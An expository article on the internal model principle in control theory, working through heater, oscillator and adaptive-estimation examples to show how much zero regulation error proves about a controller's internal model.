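# What successful regulation proves about a controller's internal model

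## What is regulation, and what is an internal model?

In control theory, regulation means holding a quantity at a desired value, or keeping it on a desired course, while outside influences push it away. A thermostat does this for room temperature. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists further applications, including suppressing vibration in helicopters, cancelling noise and controlling hard disk drives. One of the best-known results in the field is the internal model principle. Put loosely, a controller that regulates perfectly, and keeps doing so when the equipment changes slightly, must contain a model of whatever generates the signals it has to deal with.

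People outside engineering use the idea too. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes related ideas in biology, cognitive science and artificial intelligence, along with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Writers in those fields often infer from an agent's success that it contains a model of the world. How far the theorems support this inference depends on their definitions of "regulation" and "model", which are narrower than the everyday meanings.

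### A heater with integral control

Suppose a heater must keep a metal plate at a fixed temperature. The plate and heater together form the plant, the engineering term for the system under control. The regulated error, e(t), is the actual temperature minus the desired one, so it is negative when the plate is too cold. The controller receives e(t) and sets the extra heating power, u(t). The plate loses heat at a constant rate, but the controller does not receive this rate as an input.

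Boyd, in *Integral action*, a set of lecture notes, works through a plate of this kind. Its transfer function, the formula that converts changes in heating power into changes in temperature, is

G(s) = 1 / ((1 + 0.1s)(1 + 0.2s)(1 + 0.3s)).

Each of the three factors represents a lag in the plate's warming. In these units, one extra unit of steady power eventually raises the temperature by one unit, so an uncompensated heat loss of one unit leaves the plate one unit too cold.

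The simplest remedy is proportional control, which sets the heating power to a gain k times the shortfall in temperature. This reduces the error to 1/(1 + k), which is a quarter of a unit when k = 3. It cannot remove the error, because a plate at exactly the right temperature would get no extra power. A higher gain reduces the error further, but Boyd's plate becomes unstable at k = 10, so proportional control can never bring its error below one eleventh of a unit. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the general rule that error feedback alone can shrink the final error, but only with high gain.

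Boyd's second controller adds an integrator, a component that accumulates the error over time. Writing η for its contents, the controller is

η' = −2e,  u = −e + η,

where the prime means rate of change. While the plate is too cold, e is negative, η grows, and the heating power grows with it. The system can come to rest only when η stops changing, and η stops changing only when e = 0. In Boyd's simulation the temperature error does converge to zero.

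At that point the term −e contributes nothing, but the plate still loses one unit of heat, so all the extra power must come from the integrator. The integrator has to hold the value η = 1, which it reached while the plate was too cold, even though its input is now zero. The steady-state input is the control signal that keeps the error at zero, here a constant power of one unit. A controller's internal model is the part that can generate this signal by itself when the error is zero.

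The integrator's one stored number can be called a model because, when e = 0, it obeys the same equation as a constant heat loss. The integrator then satisfies η' = 0, and a constant loss d satisfies d' = 0. The solutions of this equation are all the constants, so the integrator can produce whatever steady power a constant loss requires, whether the loss is one unit or fifty. In this sense, *Adaptive Output Regulation for Multivariable Nonlinear Systems via Hybrid Identification Techniques* (Bin, 2019) describes the integral term as an internal model of the process that generates constant signals.

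The integrator models nothing beyond that. It holds no information about the temperature of the room, the path by which heat escapes or the lags of the plate, and it cannot produce an oscillation without an error to drive it. If the heat loss oscillates with an amplitude of one unit at one radian per unit of time, Boyd's transfer functions give a temperature error that oscillates forever with an amplitude of about 0.42. At three radians per unit of time, the error's amplitude is about 0.71, which is worse than the 0.61 with the controller switched off.

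### The exosystem and its initial state

Theorists treat the constant loss and the oscillating loss in one framework. They suppose that a separate system, the exosystem, generates all the disturbances and reference signals, and that it follows the equation

w' = Sw,

where w is a list of numbers (the exosystem's state) and S is a fixed matrix. The exosystem is autonomous: nothing that the plant or the controller does affects it. It need not correspond to any physical object. Baltieri and colleagues recall that Wonham called the environment in this theory a "convenient fiction", a stand-in for the disturbances that the controller has to compensate. The fiction is a compromise between two less useful assumptions, that the designer knows the disturbance in advance and that the designer knows nothing about it. Here the designer knows the family to which the signal belongs, but not which member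 will turn up.

Each elementary signal that the exosystem can generate is a mode. For a constant, S is the single number 0. For a sinusoid of frequency ω, the state has two components, with w₁' = ωw₂ and w₂' = −ωw₁. Stacking such blocks gives an exosystem with several modes, and the eigenvalues of S are then 0 for the constant and ±iω for each sinusoid. A linear plant under the influence of the exosystem has the form

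x' = Ax + Bu + Pw,  e = Cx + Qw,

where x is the plant's own state and A, B, C, P and Q are fixed matrices. Asymptotic regulation means that e(t) tends to zero while all signals stay bounded. The steady-state input is then u* = Γw, where the matrix Γ depends on the plant, so the controller has to reproduce a combination of the exosystem's modes.

The matrix S determines which signals are possible, and the initial state w(0) determines which one occurs. For a single sinusoid of amplitude a and phase φ, Wang and colleagues write the initial state as (a cos φ, −a sin φ), so S contains the frequency and w(0) contains the amplitude and phase. Liu, Chen and Huang (2008) note in *Parameter Convergence with an Adaptive Output Regulation Problem* that the same division holds for sums of sinusoids. A mode that starts with zero amplitude stays at zero. The excited modes are those with non-zero amplitude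 in the signal that occurs.

Suppose the exosystem acting on Boyd's plate has three modes: a constant and two sinusoids, of frequencies 1 and 3. Its state has five components, and the heat loss is the sum of the first, second and fourth. The controller is the one with the integrator.

| Initial state w(0) | Heat loss that occurs | Excited modes | Final temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | none | zero |
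| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | constant | zero |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 + cos t | constant, frequency 1 | oscillation of amplitude 0.42 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 + cos t + cos 3t | all three | two oscillations, of amplitudes 0.42 and 0.71 |

The exosystem and the controller are the same in every row. In the second row, regulation is perfect even though the controller has a model of only one of the three modes.

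Li and Weiss (2026), in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, call a frequency "active" if w(0) excites it and it also appears in an equivalent disturbance acting on the plant. A mode is therefore inactive if it is absent from w(0) or if it cancels before it affects the error, and Li and Weiss point out that a controller for the given signal need not account for inactive modes.

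### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established the principle for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). They concluded that the feedback path of a robust regulator must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". The exogenous signals are the outputs of the exosystem, and "reduplicated" means that a plant with several regulated errors needs a copy of the model for each. The required model is the integrator for the heater with a constant loss, and an oscillator of the same frequency for a sinusoid. The conclusion rests on four premises, each of which rules out a way of reaching zero error without a model.

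Error feedback is the premise that the controller takes its information from the error. In Wonham's formal version, the controller runs with no outside drive while the error stays at zero. The steady-state input must therefore come from inside the controller. If a second sensor measured the heat loss directly, a controller could pass the reading on to the heater and would not have to store anything.

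The loop formed by plant and controller must also be stable, meaning that it settles to rest from any starting point when the exosystem produces no signal. An integrator does not guarantee this. Boyd's integral gain of 2 works well, but a gain of 8 makes the temperature oscillate for a long time before settling, and above about 8.9 the oscillations grow.

Then the error must tend to zero from every initial state of the plant, the controller and the exosystem. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes this requirement in the problem statement, where w(0) ranges over a prescribed set and the error must vanish for every resulting signal. The last two rows of the table above show that the controller with the integrator fails this premise.

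Finally, the error must still tend to zero after small changes in the plant. Without this premise, a designer who knew that the loss was exactly one unit could fix the heater at one unit and omit the integrator. If the heater then aged and delivered only 80% of its nominal power, the fixed setting would leave the plate 0.2 units too cold, whereas an integrator would move from 1 to 1.25 and return the error to zero. Bin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a system whose output never moves whatever the input. It "regulates" against every disturbance without containing a generator of any of them, so some condition such as robustness has to rule it out.

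Francis and Wonham showed that robust regulation requires feedback of the regulated variable, so error feedback can be derived rather than assumed. Wonham therefore makes two separate claims. The first is that perfect regulation with error feedback implies an internal model. The second is that robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

This robustness applies to the plant but not to the exosystem. Bin stresses that the linear design requires perfect knowledge of S, and that an arbitrarily small error in S leaves a regulation error that does not die away. An oscillator at frequency 1.01 cannot fully cancel a disturbance at frequency 1.00, because the two drift out of step.

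### Adaptive internal models

That sensitivity is a practical problem. A fixed internal model can handle unknown amplitudes and phases because its state adjusts to them. The integrator in the heater, for example, settled at the right value although nobody had specified the heat loss. But the model's frequency depends on the coefficients of its equations, and an engineer who has to suppress the vibration of a machine whose speed is unknown cannot fix those coefficients in advance.

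An adaptive internal model is one whose parameters, such as its frequencies, change during operation in response to measurements. Such models can handle sums of finitely many sinusoids of unknown frequency, amplitude and phase, according to *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2025). Liu and colleagues study one design in which the tracking error drives the parameter estimates directly, and there are as many unknown parameters as the internal model has dimensions. They note that earlier work on this method showed that the error tends to zero but did not address whether the estimates reach their true values. Convergence of the estimates to the true values is called identification, and it does not follow automatically from the error tending to zero.

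Li and Weiss estimate the frequencies separately from the control. From the measured error and the known control input, they compute a residual signal that does not depend on the control. They analyse this signal in successive blocks of time, each twice as long as the one before, and look for peaks in its frequency content above a threshold that falls from block to block. The frequencies they find determine the controller. Without noise, the tracking error converges to zero, and the method recovers the number and values of the active frequencies. Li and Weiss state explicitly that they target this active set, not necessarily everything in S. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) similarly distinguish the components that a regulator models from those that are "actually excited".

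This distinction matters when inferring what a system contains from how it behaves, as biologists routinely do. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, adapts to a constant level of a chemical attractant, meaning that a signalling quantity inside the cell returns to the same value whatever the level is. Bin and colleagues explain this by an integrator whose memory is the chemical state of a receptor. They ask what follows about a system's internal structure if experiments show that it regulates against all inputs in some class, which they take to be the question behind the internal model principle. But an experimenter applies particular inputs and extrapolates from them to the class.

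The theorem assumes that the controller succeeds on every signal the exosystem can generate. An observer sees it succeed only on the signals that occurred, which in the simplest case are the single trajectory from one initial state w(0). Someone watching Boyd's plate in the second row of the table would see the error go to zero and stay there. Watching longer would reveal nothing more, because the two missing sinusoids would never appear. If zero error on all signals proves that a controller contains a model of the whole exosystem, how much of a model does zero error on the observed signals prove?

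## What does zero error prove about a controller with fixed settings?

A controller has fixed settings if the coefficients in its equations never change, as in the heater with the integrator. Suppose such a controller and its plant are linear, each has one input and one output, and the controller receives only the error. If the error goes to zero, the controller must contain an exact model of every frequency that was present in the disturbance and could affect the error. Zero error doesn't require the controller to model any other frequencies.

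### One frequency at a time

Let P(s) be the plant's transfer function and C(s) the controller's. At s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, a transfer function's value is a complex number whose magnitude is the factor by which the system multiplies the amplitude of a steady sinusoid of frequency ω. A pole is a value of s at which the function becomes infinite, and a zero is a value at which it equals zero. The heater's controller is C(s) = 1 + 2/s, which has a pole at s = 0. The term s/(s² + ω²) represents an oscillator of frequency ω and has poles at jω and −jω, so a controller contains an internal model of that frequency exactly when it has poles at those values.

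Suppose that a disturbance d adds to the control signal u at the plant's input, and that the desired output is zero. The loop then satisfies

e = P(u + d),  u = −Ce,

and eliminating u gives

e = P/(1 + PC) · d.

If the loop is stable, the influence of the initial states of the plant and the controller dies away. A disturbance of amplitude a and frequency ω then leaves an error of the same frequency, with amplitude

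a · |P(jω) / (1 + P(jω)C(jω))|.

Suppose the error at frequency ω is zero, a is not zero, and the plant has no zero at jω. Then the fraction can be zero only if C(jω) is infinite, so C must have a pole at jω. If a = 0, the error at that frequency is zero for any C that keeps the loop stable.

A disturbance with several frequencies leaves an error that is a sum of sinusoids, one for each frequency. Sinusoids of different frequencies can't keep cancelling each other, so their sum tends to zero only if every amplitude is zero. The condition on C therefore applies to each excited frequency separately.

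If the error must be zero for every initial state of the exosystem, the full internal model principle holds again, because each mode has a non-zero amplitude for some initial state. For sinusoids of distinct frequencies, zero error in a single run that contains all of them proves the same thing.

The exception for plant zeros matters because a plant with a zero at jω blocks that frequency. A disturbance at that frequency entering at the plant's input never reaches the error, so the controller needs no model of it. A stable loop could not include such a model, because the plant would also block the output of an oscillator at that frequency, and feedback could not damp it. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022), in *Harmonic internal models for structurally robust periodic output regulation*, recall that robust regulation of a linear plant is possible only if the plant has no zero at any of the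 exosystem's modes. They call this the non-resonance condition.

Like the first of Wonham's two claims, the derivation assumes error feedback and a stable loop but not robustness. Wonham proves that claim in a much more general setting, using only sets and functions. During perfect regulation, the controller's sequence of states copies the exosystem's. The proof needs one further assumption, that the controller's states are enough to distinguish the exosystem's states during perfect regulation. Wonham notes that replacing the exosystem with its observable part could remove the need for this assumption.

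A similar replacement handles modes with zero amplitude. A smaller exosystem containing only the excited modes would have generated the same disturbance. Applying the principle to this smaller exosystem gives the conclusion that the observation supports.

### A controller with one right frequency and one wrong one

Take an exosystem with two frequencies, 1 and 3, and let

P(s) = 1/(s + 1),  C(s) = 1 + s/(s² + 1) + s/(s² + 4).

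The controller has a proportional term and two oscillators, with frequencies 1 and 2. It models the exosystem's lower frequency correctly and its higher frequency wrongly.

The loop is stable if 1/P + C is never zero for any s whose real part is zero or positive. Here

1/P + C = s + 2 + s/(s² + 1) + s/(s² + 4).

For such an s, the real part of s + 2 is at least 2. An oscillator term with frequency ν equals 1/(s + ν²/s). Neither s nor ν²/s has a negative real part, so neither their sum nor its reciprocal does. The real part of 1/P + C is therefore at least 2, so the expression cannot be zero. The argument holds for any ν, so the loop stays stable whatever frequency a designer chooses for the second oscillator.

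If the disturbance contains only frequency 1, the error vanishes because C has a pole at j. In the steady state, the oscillator at frequency 1 produces a sinusoid that cancels the disturbance. The oscillator at frequency 2 comes to rest, because every signal in the settled loop has frequency 1, and an oscillator of frequency 2 with no input can produce only a signal of frequency 2 or no signal at all. Recordings of the controller's internal signals after the loop has settled would therefore show no trace of frequency 2.

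A unit disturbance at frequency 3 exposes the mistake. At s = 3j,

1/P + C = 2 + 3j − 0.375j − 0.6j = 2 + 2.025j,

so the error has amplitude 1/|2 + 2.025j| ≈ 0.35. The same calculation for other choices of the second oscillator gives the following errors.

| Frequency of the second oscillator | Error with a unit disturbance at frequency 1 | Error with a unit disturbance at frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|
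| no second oscillator | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 |

All six controllers regulate perfectly when only frequency 1 is present, so perfect regulation is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Their errors at frequency 3 differ widely. Without control, a unit disturbance at frequency 3 would produce an error of about 0.32, and the controller with its second oscillator at 2 produces a larger error than that. Moving that oscillator from 2 to 2.8 brings the model closer to the truth but raises the error to 0.50. A wrong model can therefore cause more error than a missing one, and the error does not fall steadily as the model improves.

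Even at frequency 1, zero error determines little about the controller beyond the frequency of one oscillator. The controller must have a pole at exactly j, but multiplying the term s/(s² + 1) by any positive number leaves the loop stable and the final error at zero. The proportional gain can also vary over a wide range.

### Small errors and zero errors

The proof works only if the error is exactly zero. If the first oscillator had frequency 1.01, a unit disturbance at frequency 1 would leave an error of amplitude 0.02. An error that small isn't evidence of an approximate model, because a purely proportional controller with C = 99, which contains no oscillator, leaves an error of only 1/|100 + j| ≈ 0.01 in the same loop.

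A small error at a given frequency shows that the controller responds strongly there, which can come from a pole near that frequency or from high gain. Real measurements contain noise, so an observer never sees an error of exactly zero. Inferring a model from a small error therefore also requires some reason to think that the gain is too low to explain the result.

### A model in the plant

The pole has to be in the controller because the disturbance in the derivation enters at the plant's input. For a reference signal r that the output should follow, the error is −r/(1 + PC), and a pole in either P or C can make it vanish. *The Internal Model Principle* (Żak, 2018) states that, in a stable loop, this error tends to zero if and only if the poles of the reference signal are among the combined poles of the plant and the controller. The controller therefore has to supply those poles only when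 the plant lacks them.

A proportional controller can bring a motor to any fixed position with no final error if the motor's input sets its speed and its output is its position. Such a motor is already an integrator, so the internal model is in the motor rather than the controller. If the motor's pole moved slightly away from zero, it would no longer be an exact integrator and the final error would not vanish, so a robust design needs the integrator in the controller.

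In Żak's worked examples, a controller passes one test and fails another because its model is incomplete. The plant is 1/(s + 2) and the controller is the integrator 1/s. The error tends to zero when the reference is constant, but when the reference is a ramp rising at one unit per unit of time, the output ends up trailing it by 2 units.

The same exosystem, w₁' = w₂ and w₂' = 0 with w₁ as the reference, can generate both the ramp (w₂(0) = 1) and the constant (w₂(0) = 0). It has a double pole at zero, whereas the controller has a single one. An observer who saw only constant references would have no evidence of this difference.

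Adding the missing pole does not by itself eliminate the error. Żak replaces the controller with the double integrator 1/s², which contains the complete model, but the error diverges because the loop is unstable. The controller (s + 1)/s² has the same double pole and stabilises this plant, so it follows both constants and ramps with no final error.

### Exact cancellation with extra measurements

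In the example with frequencies 1 and 3, a controller with a sensor for the disturbance could set u = −d and get zero error at every frequency without an internal model. But if the plant's response to u weakened slightly, part of the disturbance would get through. Bin notes that fixed formulas of this kind fail when the plant changes slightly, so the robustness premise excludes them.

### Nonlinear plants

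A nonlinear plant has no transfer function, so the calculation above does not apply to it. A sinusoidal input generally also produces responses at multiples of its frequency, called harmonics. In *Francis-Wonham nonlinear viewpoint in output regulation of minimum phase systems*, Astolfi, Praly and Marconi use a lemma that does not require transfer functions. If the error drives an oscillator of frequency ω, and both settle into motion with period 2π/ω, then the error has no component at frequency ω.

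An error component at frequency ω would resonate with the oscillator, pushing it in step with its own motion and changing its state by the same amount in every period. The oscillator could never return to the state in which it began the period, so if it does return, the component must be absent. The lemma holds however the plant produces the error, so the plant may be nonlinear.

To use the lemma, a designer must ensure that the loop settles into a periodic motion. Astolfi and colleagues do this in *Harmonic internal models* for small disturbances of known period. Their controller contains an integrator and oscillators at the disturbance's basic frequency and a chosen number of its multiples. In the steady state, the error has no constant part and no component at any of the oscillators' frequencies, even after small changes in the plant. Components at other multiples may remain.

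In their simulation, the disturbance is a constant plus one sinusoid, and the plant is nonlinear because its response to the control signal depends on its own state. With an integrator and one oscillator at the sinusoid's frequency, the controller contains a complete model of the exosystem. That would be enough for zero error if the plant were linear, but here an error of about 0.01 remains. With three oscillators the error falls to 0.00012, and with five it falls to 0.000013.

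In *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021) obtain stronger results for a narrower class of plants, in which the control signal acts directly on the rate of change of the error. If the controller has oscillators at the first n multiples of the basic frequency, the integral of the squared error over one period is at most a constant divided by (n + 1)². With infinitely many oscillators, the error tends to zero.

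They also tested oscillators with wrong frequencies. The plant had a period of 1, and without an internal model, most of the error was in its constant part and first four harmonics. With an integrator alone, the largest error was 0.3074. The table gives the largest error after the loop had settled, for an integrator combined with different numbers of oscillators at multiples of either the correct basic frequency or a wrong one.

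| Number of oscillators | Basic frequency correct | 1% too low | 5% too low | 62% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0917 | 0.1145 | 0.2045 | 0.2915 |
| 2 | 0.0178 | 0.0835 | 0.2038 | 0.2928 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0837 | 0.2041 | 0.2929 |
| 4 | 0.00000003 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

When the basic frequency is correct, each added oscillator removes one more harmonic. When it is 62% too high (the true value multiplied by the golden ratio), three oscillators reduce the error hardly more than the integrator alone does. The loop still settles in every case, as the theorem guarantees for any basic frequency, so stable operation is no evidence that the model's frequencies are right. The wrong frequencies showed up as errors in this experiment, but without the harmonics they would have gone unnoticed, as in the linear example.

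*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2022) extends the result to any finite list of copied frequencies, even if they are not multiples of one another, provided that the loop stays stable and its signals have well-defined components at those frequencies.

All these theorems show that if the controller contains the oscillator, the corresponding component is absent from the error. They do not show that an absent component means the controller contains the oscillator. A component can also be absent from the error of a nonlinear plant because nothing excited it, or because the plant happened to suppress it.

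An error that vanished completely would show more. With error feedback, the steady-state input must then come from inside the controller even if the plant is nonlinear, as Bin and colleagues point out in their review of internal models. But for some nonlinear plants, no controller with smooth equations and finitely many state variables can achieve zero error robustly, as the paper by Bin and colleagues on robustness proves with a very simple plant,

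x' = sin t + u,  e = x.

Unchanged, this plant needs only an oscillator of frequency 1. In the proof, the plant can change by a small continuous function of the exosystem's state, (sin t, cos t). We can choose the function to add any sufficiently small combination of the integer frequencies from 1 to N to the disturbance. To produce every such combination, the exosystem and the controller together need at least 2N + 1 state variables. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of state variables is enough.

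The proof changes only the plant and keeps the exosystem fixed. Arbitrarily small nonlinear changes can make the controller fail, so no smooth, finite controller can satisfy the principle's robustness premise for such plants. Such a controller can robustly keep particular frequencies out of the error.

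## What does zero error prove about a controller that learns?

An adaptive controller starts with wrong settings and adjusts them until the error disappears. Some of the settings can still be wrong at that point, so its success is not necessarily stronger evidence of an accurate model than the success of a controller with fixed settings. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) equates learning with accurate parameter estimation, and by that definition an adaptive controller can regulate perfectly without having learned.

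If the estimates settle, zero error shows, as it did for fixed settings, that the model contains every excited frequency that affects the steady-state input. The remaining parameters are guaranteed to be right only if two further conditions hold, which Liu and colleagues give in their 2008 paper.

### How the error drives the estimates

Liu and colleagues study a class of nonlinear plants with an exosystem of unknown frequencies. In the simplest case, the control signal acts directly on the rate of change of the error, and the internal model is

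η' = Mη + Nu.

Here η has s components, and the designer chooses M and N so that η dies away when u is zero. Let τ(t) be the list of the steady-state input and its first s − 1 derivatives. During perfect regulation η equals Tτ, where T is an invertible matrix that depends on the unknown frequencies, and the steady-state input equals ΨTτ, where Ψ is a row of s numbers. Ψ also depends on the frequencies, so the controller has to use an estimate of it, Ψ̂. The control signal and the update law are

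u = −kρ(e)e + Ψ̂η,  Ψ̂' = −eηᵀ,

where ρ is a positive function and the gain k grows at the rate ρ(e)e². The update law cannot compare Ψ̂ with Ψ, because nobody knows Ψ. It uses only the error, and when the error is zero the estimates stop changing.

A simplified loop shows why the error vanishes. Suppose that the plant is e' = u − ΨTτ, that the feedback term is just −ke with a constant k, and that η has already reached Tτ. Then

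e' = −ke + (Ψ̂ − Ψ)Tτ.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and never increases as the loop runs. Here it is the squared error plus the squared parameter error,

V = e² + |Ψ̂ − Ψ|².

Differentiating V and inserting the update law gives

V' = −2ke² + 2e(Ψ̂ − Ψ)Tτ − 2e(Ψ̂ − Ψ)Tτ = −2ke².

The update law makes the last two terms cancel, so the proof works for any value of Ψ. But the cancellation also removes the parameter error from V', so V can stop decreasing while the parameter error is still large. In the full proof, V has extra terms for the plant's internal state, the mismatch between η and Tτ, and the gain. The bound on V' contains the regulated error, the internal state and the mismatch, but again not the parameter error.

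Since V starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, the integral of e² over all time is finite. That alone would still allow e to have ever narrower spikes. Barbalat's lemma rules them out, because it proves that a uniformly continuous function with a finite integral over all time tends to zero. All signals in the loop are bounded, so e cannot change arbitrarily fast. This makes e² uniformly continuous, so e → 0.

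A second use of the lemma shows that e' → 0 as well. Both e' and ke then vanish from the error equation, which leaves

(Ψ̂ − Ψ)Tτ → 0.

Liu and colleagues obtain the same limit for the full design. The parameter error, multiplied by the signal that occurred, tends to zero, but this doesn't imply that Ψ̂ → Ψ. An error in Ψ̂ can persist if it is perpendicular to every value that Tτ takes, because such an error has no effect on the control signal.

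The estimates need not converge, even though their rate of change tends to zero. For example, the rate of change of sin(log(1 + t)) also tends to zero, but the function never stops oscillating between −1 and 1.

Other designs also regulate without identifying the parameters. The controller in Marino and Tomei's *Global Tracking for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* cancels unknown sinusoidal disturbances when only the order of the exosystem is known, and their theorem places no condition on which modes are excited. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) observe in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* that the error in several earlier designs can decay to zero without every frequency being excited, although estimating the frequencies would require all of them to be excited.

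Zha and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems*, extend exact regulation to plants that change over time, and they state that the parameter estimates need not converge. One of their examples is the plant

y' = −y + (2 + μ + sin t)u,

whose output y must follow a constant w. The number μ is unknown and lies between −½ and ½. The steady-state input is w/(2 + μ + sin t). If w happens to be zero, this input is zero for every μ, so perfect regulation reveals nothing about μ.

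### The frequencies that a tuned model must contain

Although Ψ̂ can be wrong, it cannot be wrong in every respect. Suppose that the estimates in the design by Liu and colleagues settle at some value Ψ̂. With the error at zero, the internal model runs by itself with u = Ψ̂η, so it obeys

η' = (M + NΨ̂)η.

The signal Tτ obeys the same kind of equation with the true parameters, (Tτ)' = (M + NΨ)Tτ. Since Ψ̂Tτ and ΨTτ are equal at all times, we can replace Ψ by Ψ̂:

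(Tτ)' = (M + NΨ̂)Tτ.

The tuned model can therefore generate the signal that occurred, even if its parameters are wrong. If the signal contains frequency ω, then Tτ contains a term v·exp(jωt) with a non-zero vector v. Terms of different frequencies must satisfy the equation separately, so

(M + NΨ̂)v = jωv,

which means that jω is an eigenvalue of the tuned model. If frequency ω is absent, then v = 0 and the equation reads 0 = 0, whatever Ψ̂ is.

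This argument needs no transfer functions, so it also covers the nonlinear plants that Liu and colleagues study.

### A line of models that all give zero error

Take a model with four state variables whose eigenvalues are the roots of

s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂,

and let the true exosystem have frequencies 1 and 3. Since (s² + 1)(s² + 9) = s⁴ + 10s² + 9, the true parameters are (θ₁, θ₂) = (10, 9). Suppose that only frequency 1 is excited. The model then needs a root at s = j, and inserting s = j into the polynomial gives

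1 − θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.

This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. The line contains the true pair (10, 9), but also (5, 4), which belongs to a model with frequencies 1 and 2. At every point on the line, the polynomial factors into (s² + 1)(s² + θ₂), so for any positive θ₂ the second oscillator has frequency √θ₂. The two-oscillator controller from the previous section perfectly regulates a disturbance of frequency 1 for every positive θ₂.

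If frequency 3 is excited too, the model also needs a root at s = 3j, which gives

81 − 9θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 80 − 8θ₁ = 0, so θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 9. The table lists each left-hand side for several models. A model can regulate a frequency perfectly only if its entry for that frequency is zero.

| (θ₁, θ₂) | Frequencies in the model | 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ | 81 − 9θ₁ + θ₂ |
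|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 40 |
| (2, 1) | 1 twice | 0 | 64 |
| (17, 16) | 1 and 4 | 0 | −56 |
| (13, 36) | 2 and 3 | 24 | 0 |

Where on the line the estimates end up depends on where they start. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, analyse a standard rule that changes each estimate in proportion to the prediction error times the signal that the parameter multiplies. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the learner can measure the steady-state input cos t and its derivatives, and predicts the fourth derivative from the others. Its prediction error is then p cos t, where p = 1 − θ̂₁ + θ̂₂, and the rule becomes

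θ̂₁' = p cos² t,  θ̂₂' = −p cos² t.

The sum θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ never changes, and p decays to zero. The estimates therefore move straight towards the line and stop at its nearest point. Estimates that start at (3, 6) end at the false pair (5, 4), and estimates that start at (9, 10) end at the true pair (10, 9). Both runs reduce the prediction error to zero. The signal supplies the same single equation in both runs, so the second ends with the right model only because its starting estimates had the same sum as the true values.

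Restricting the model to two parameters assumes that the designer already knows it consists of undamped oscillators. A design that estimates all four coefficients of s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ has more freedom. Requiring a root at s = j gives two equations, a₁ = a₃ and a₀ = a₂ − 1, whose solutions form a plane. The polynomials on this plane have the form (s² + 1)(s² + a₃s + a₀). When a₃ and a₀ are positive, the second factor describes a motion that dies away, so only the first factor represents a persistent signal.

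### When the estimates must be right

Liu and colleagues prove that Ψ̂ → Ψ if the internal model has minimal dimension and no component of the steady-state input has zero amplitude on the trajectory the exosystem actually follows. A model has minimal dimension if it has the fewest state variables that can generate the steady-state input for every trajectory the exosystem could follow. The theorem also assumes that the exosystem's signal is periodic, though they say that a known argument could remove this assumption. In their simulation, which meets both conditions, all four estimates reach their true values.

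The proof relies on persistent excitation. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give the standard definition: a signal f(t) with n components is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that

∫ f(r)f(r)ᵀ dr ≥ αI, with the integral taken from t to t + T,

for every t ≥ 0. The inequality between matrices means that for every vector c of length 1, the integral of (cᵀf)² over any window of length T is at least α. In other words, the signal must keep moving in every direction, and there must be a fixed time within which it covers them all. Borghesi and colleagues note that this condition is necessary and sufficient for uniform exponential convergence of the parameters in several adaptive schemes.

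In the example above, the signals that multiply θ₁ and θ₂ are the second derivative of the steady-state input and the input itself. When the input is cos t, they are (−cos t, cos t). Their sum is always zero, so c = (1, 1)/√2 violates the condition for every T. When the input is cos t + cos 3t, they are

(−cos t − 9 cos 3t, cos t + cos 3t),

and the integral over a window of length 2π is π times the matrix with rows (82, −10) and (−10, 2). Its determinant is positive, and the condition holds with α ≈ 2.4.

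Liu and colleagues use an equivalent form of the condition for bounded signals. Suppose the parameter error did not tend to zero. It would then exceed some fixed amount at arbitrarily late times. Since the estimates change ever more slowly, the error would be almost constant over the window of length T after each such time. But a persistently exciting signal cannot stay nearly perpendicular to a fixed vector throughout such a window, so the product (Ψ̂ − Ψ)ᵀτ would keep returning to values well away from zero, which contradicts the limit proved earlier.

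It remains to show that τ is persistently exciting. For a row of constants c = (c₁, …, c_s), the product cτ is zero at all times only if

c₁ + c₂(jω) + … + c_s(jω)^(s−1) = 0

for every frequency ω in the steady-state input, where a sinusoid counts twice, as ω and −ω, and a constant counts once. The left-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most s − 1, so it has at most s − 1 roots unless all the constants are zero. A minimal model has exactly s frequencies to generate. If all of them are present, the polynomial would need s roots, so c must be zero.

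The same count explains why Liu and colleagues call both conditions "indispensable". If the model has more than s dimensions, the polynomial can have a higher degree and vanish at all s frequencies without being zero everywhere. If the model is minimal but one component has zero amplitude, there are fewer than s equations for the s constants. In both cases c can be non-zero, and the estimates can be wrong in the direction of c without producing an error.

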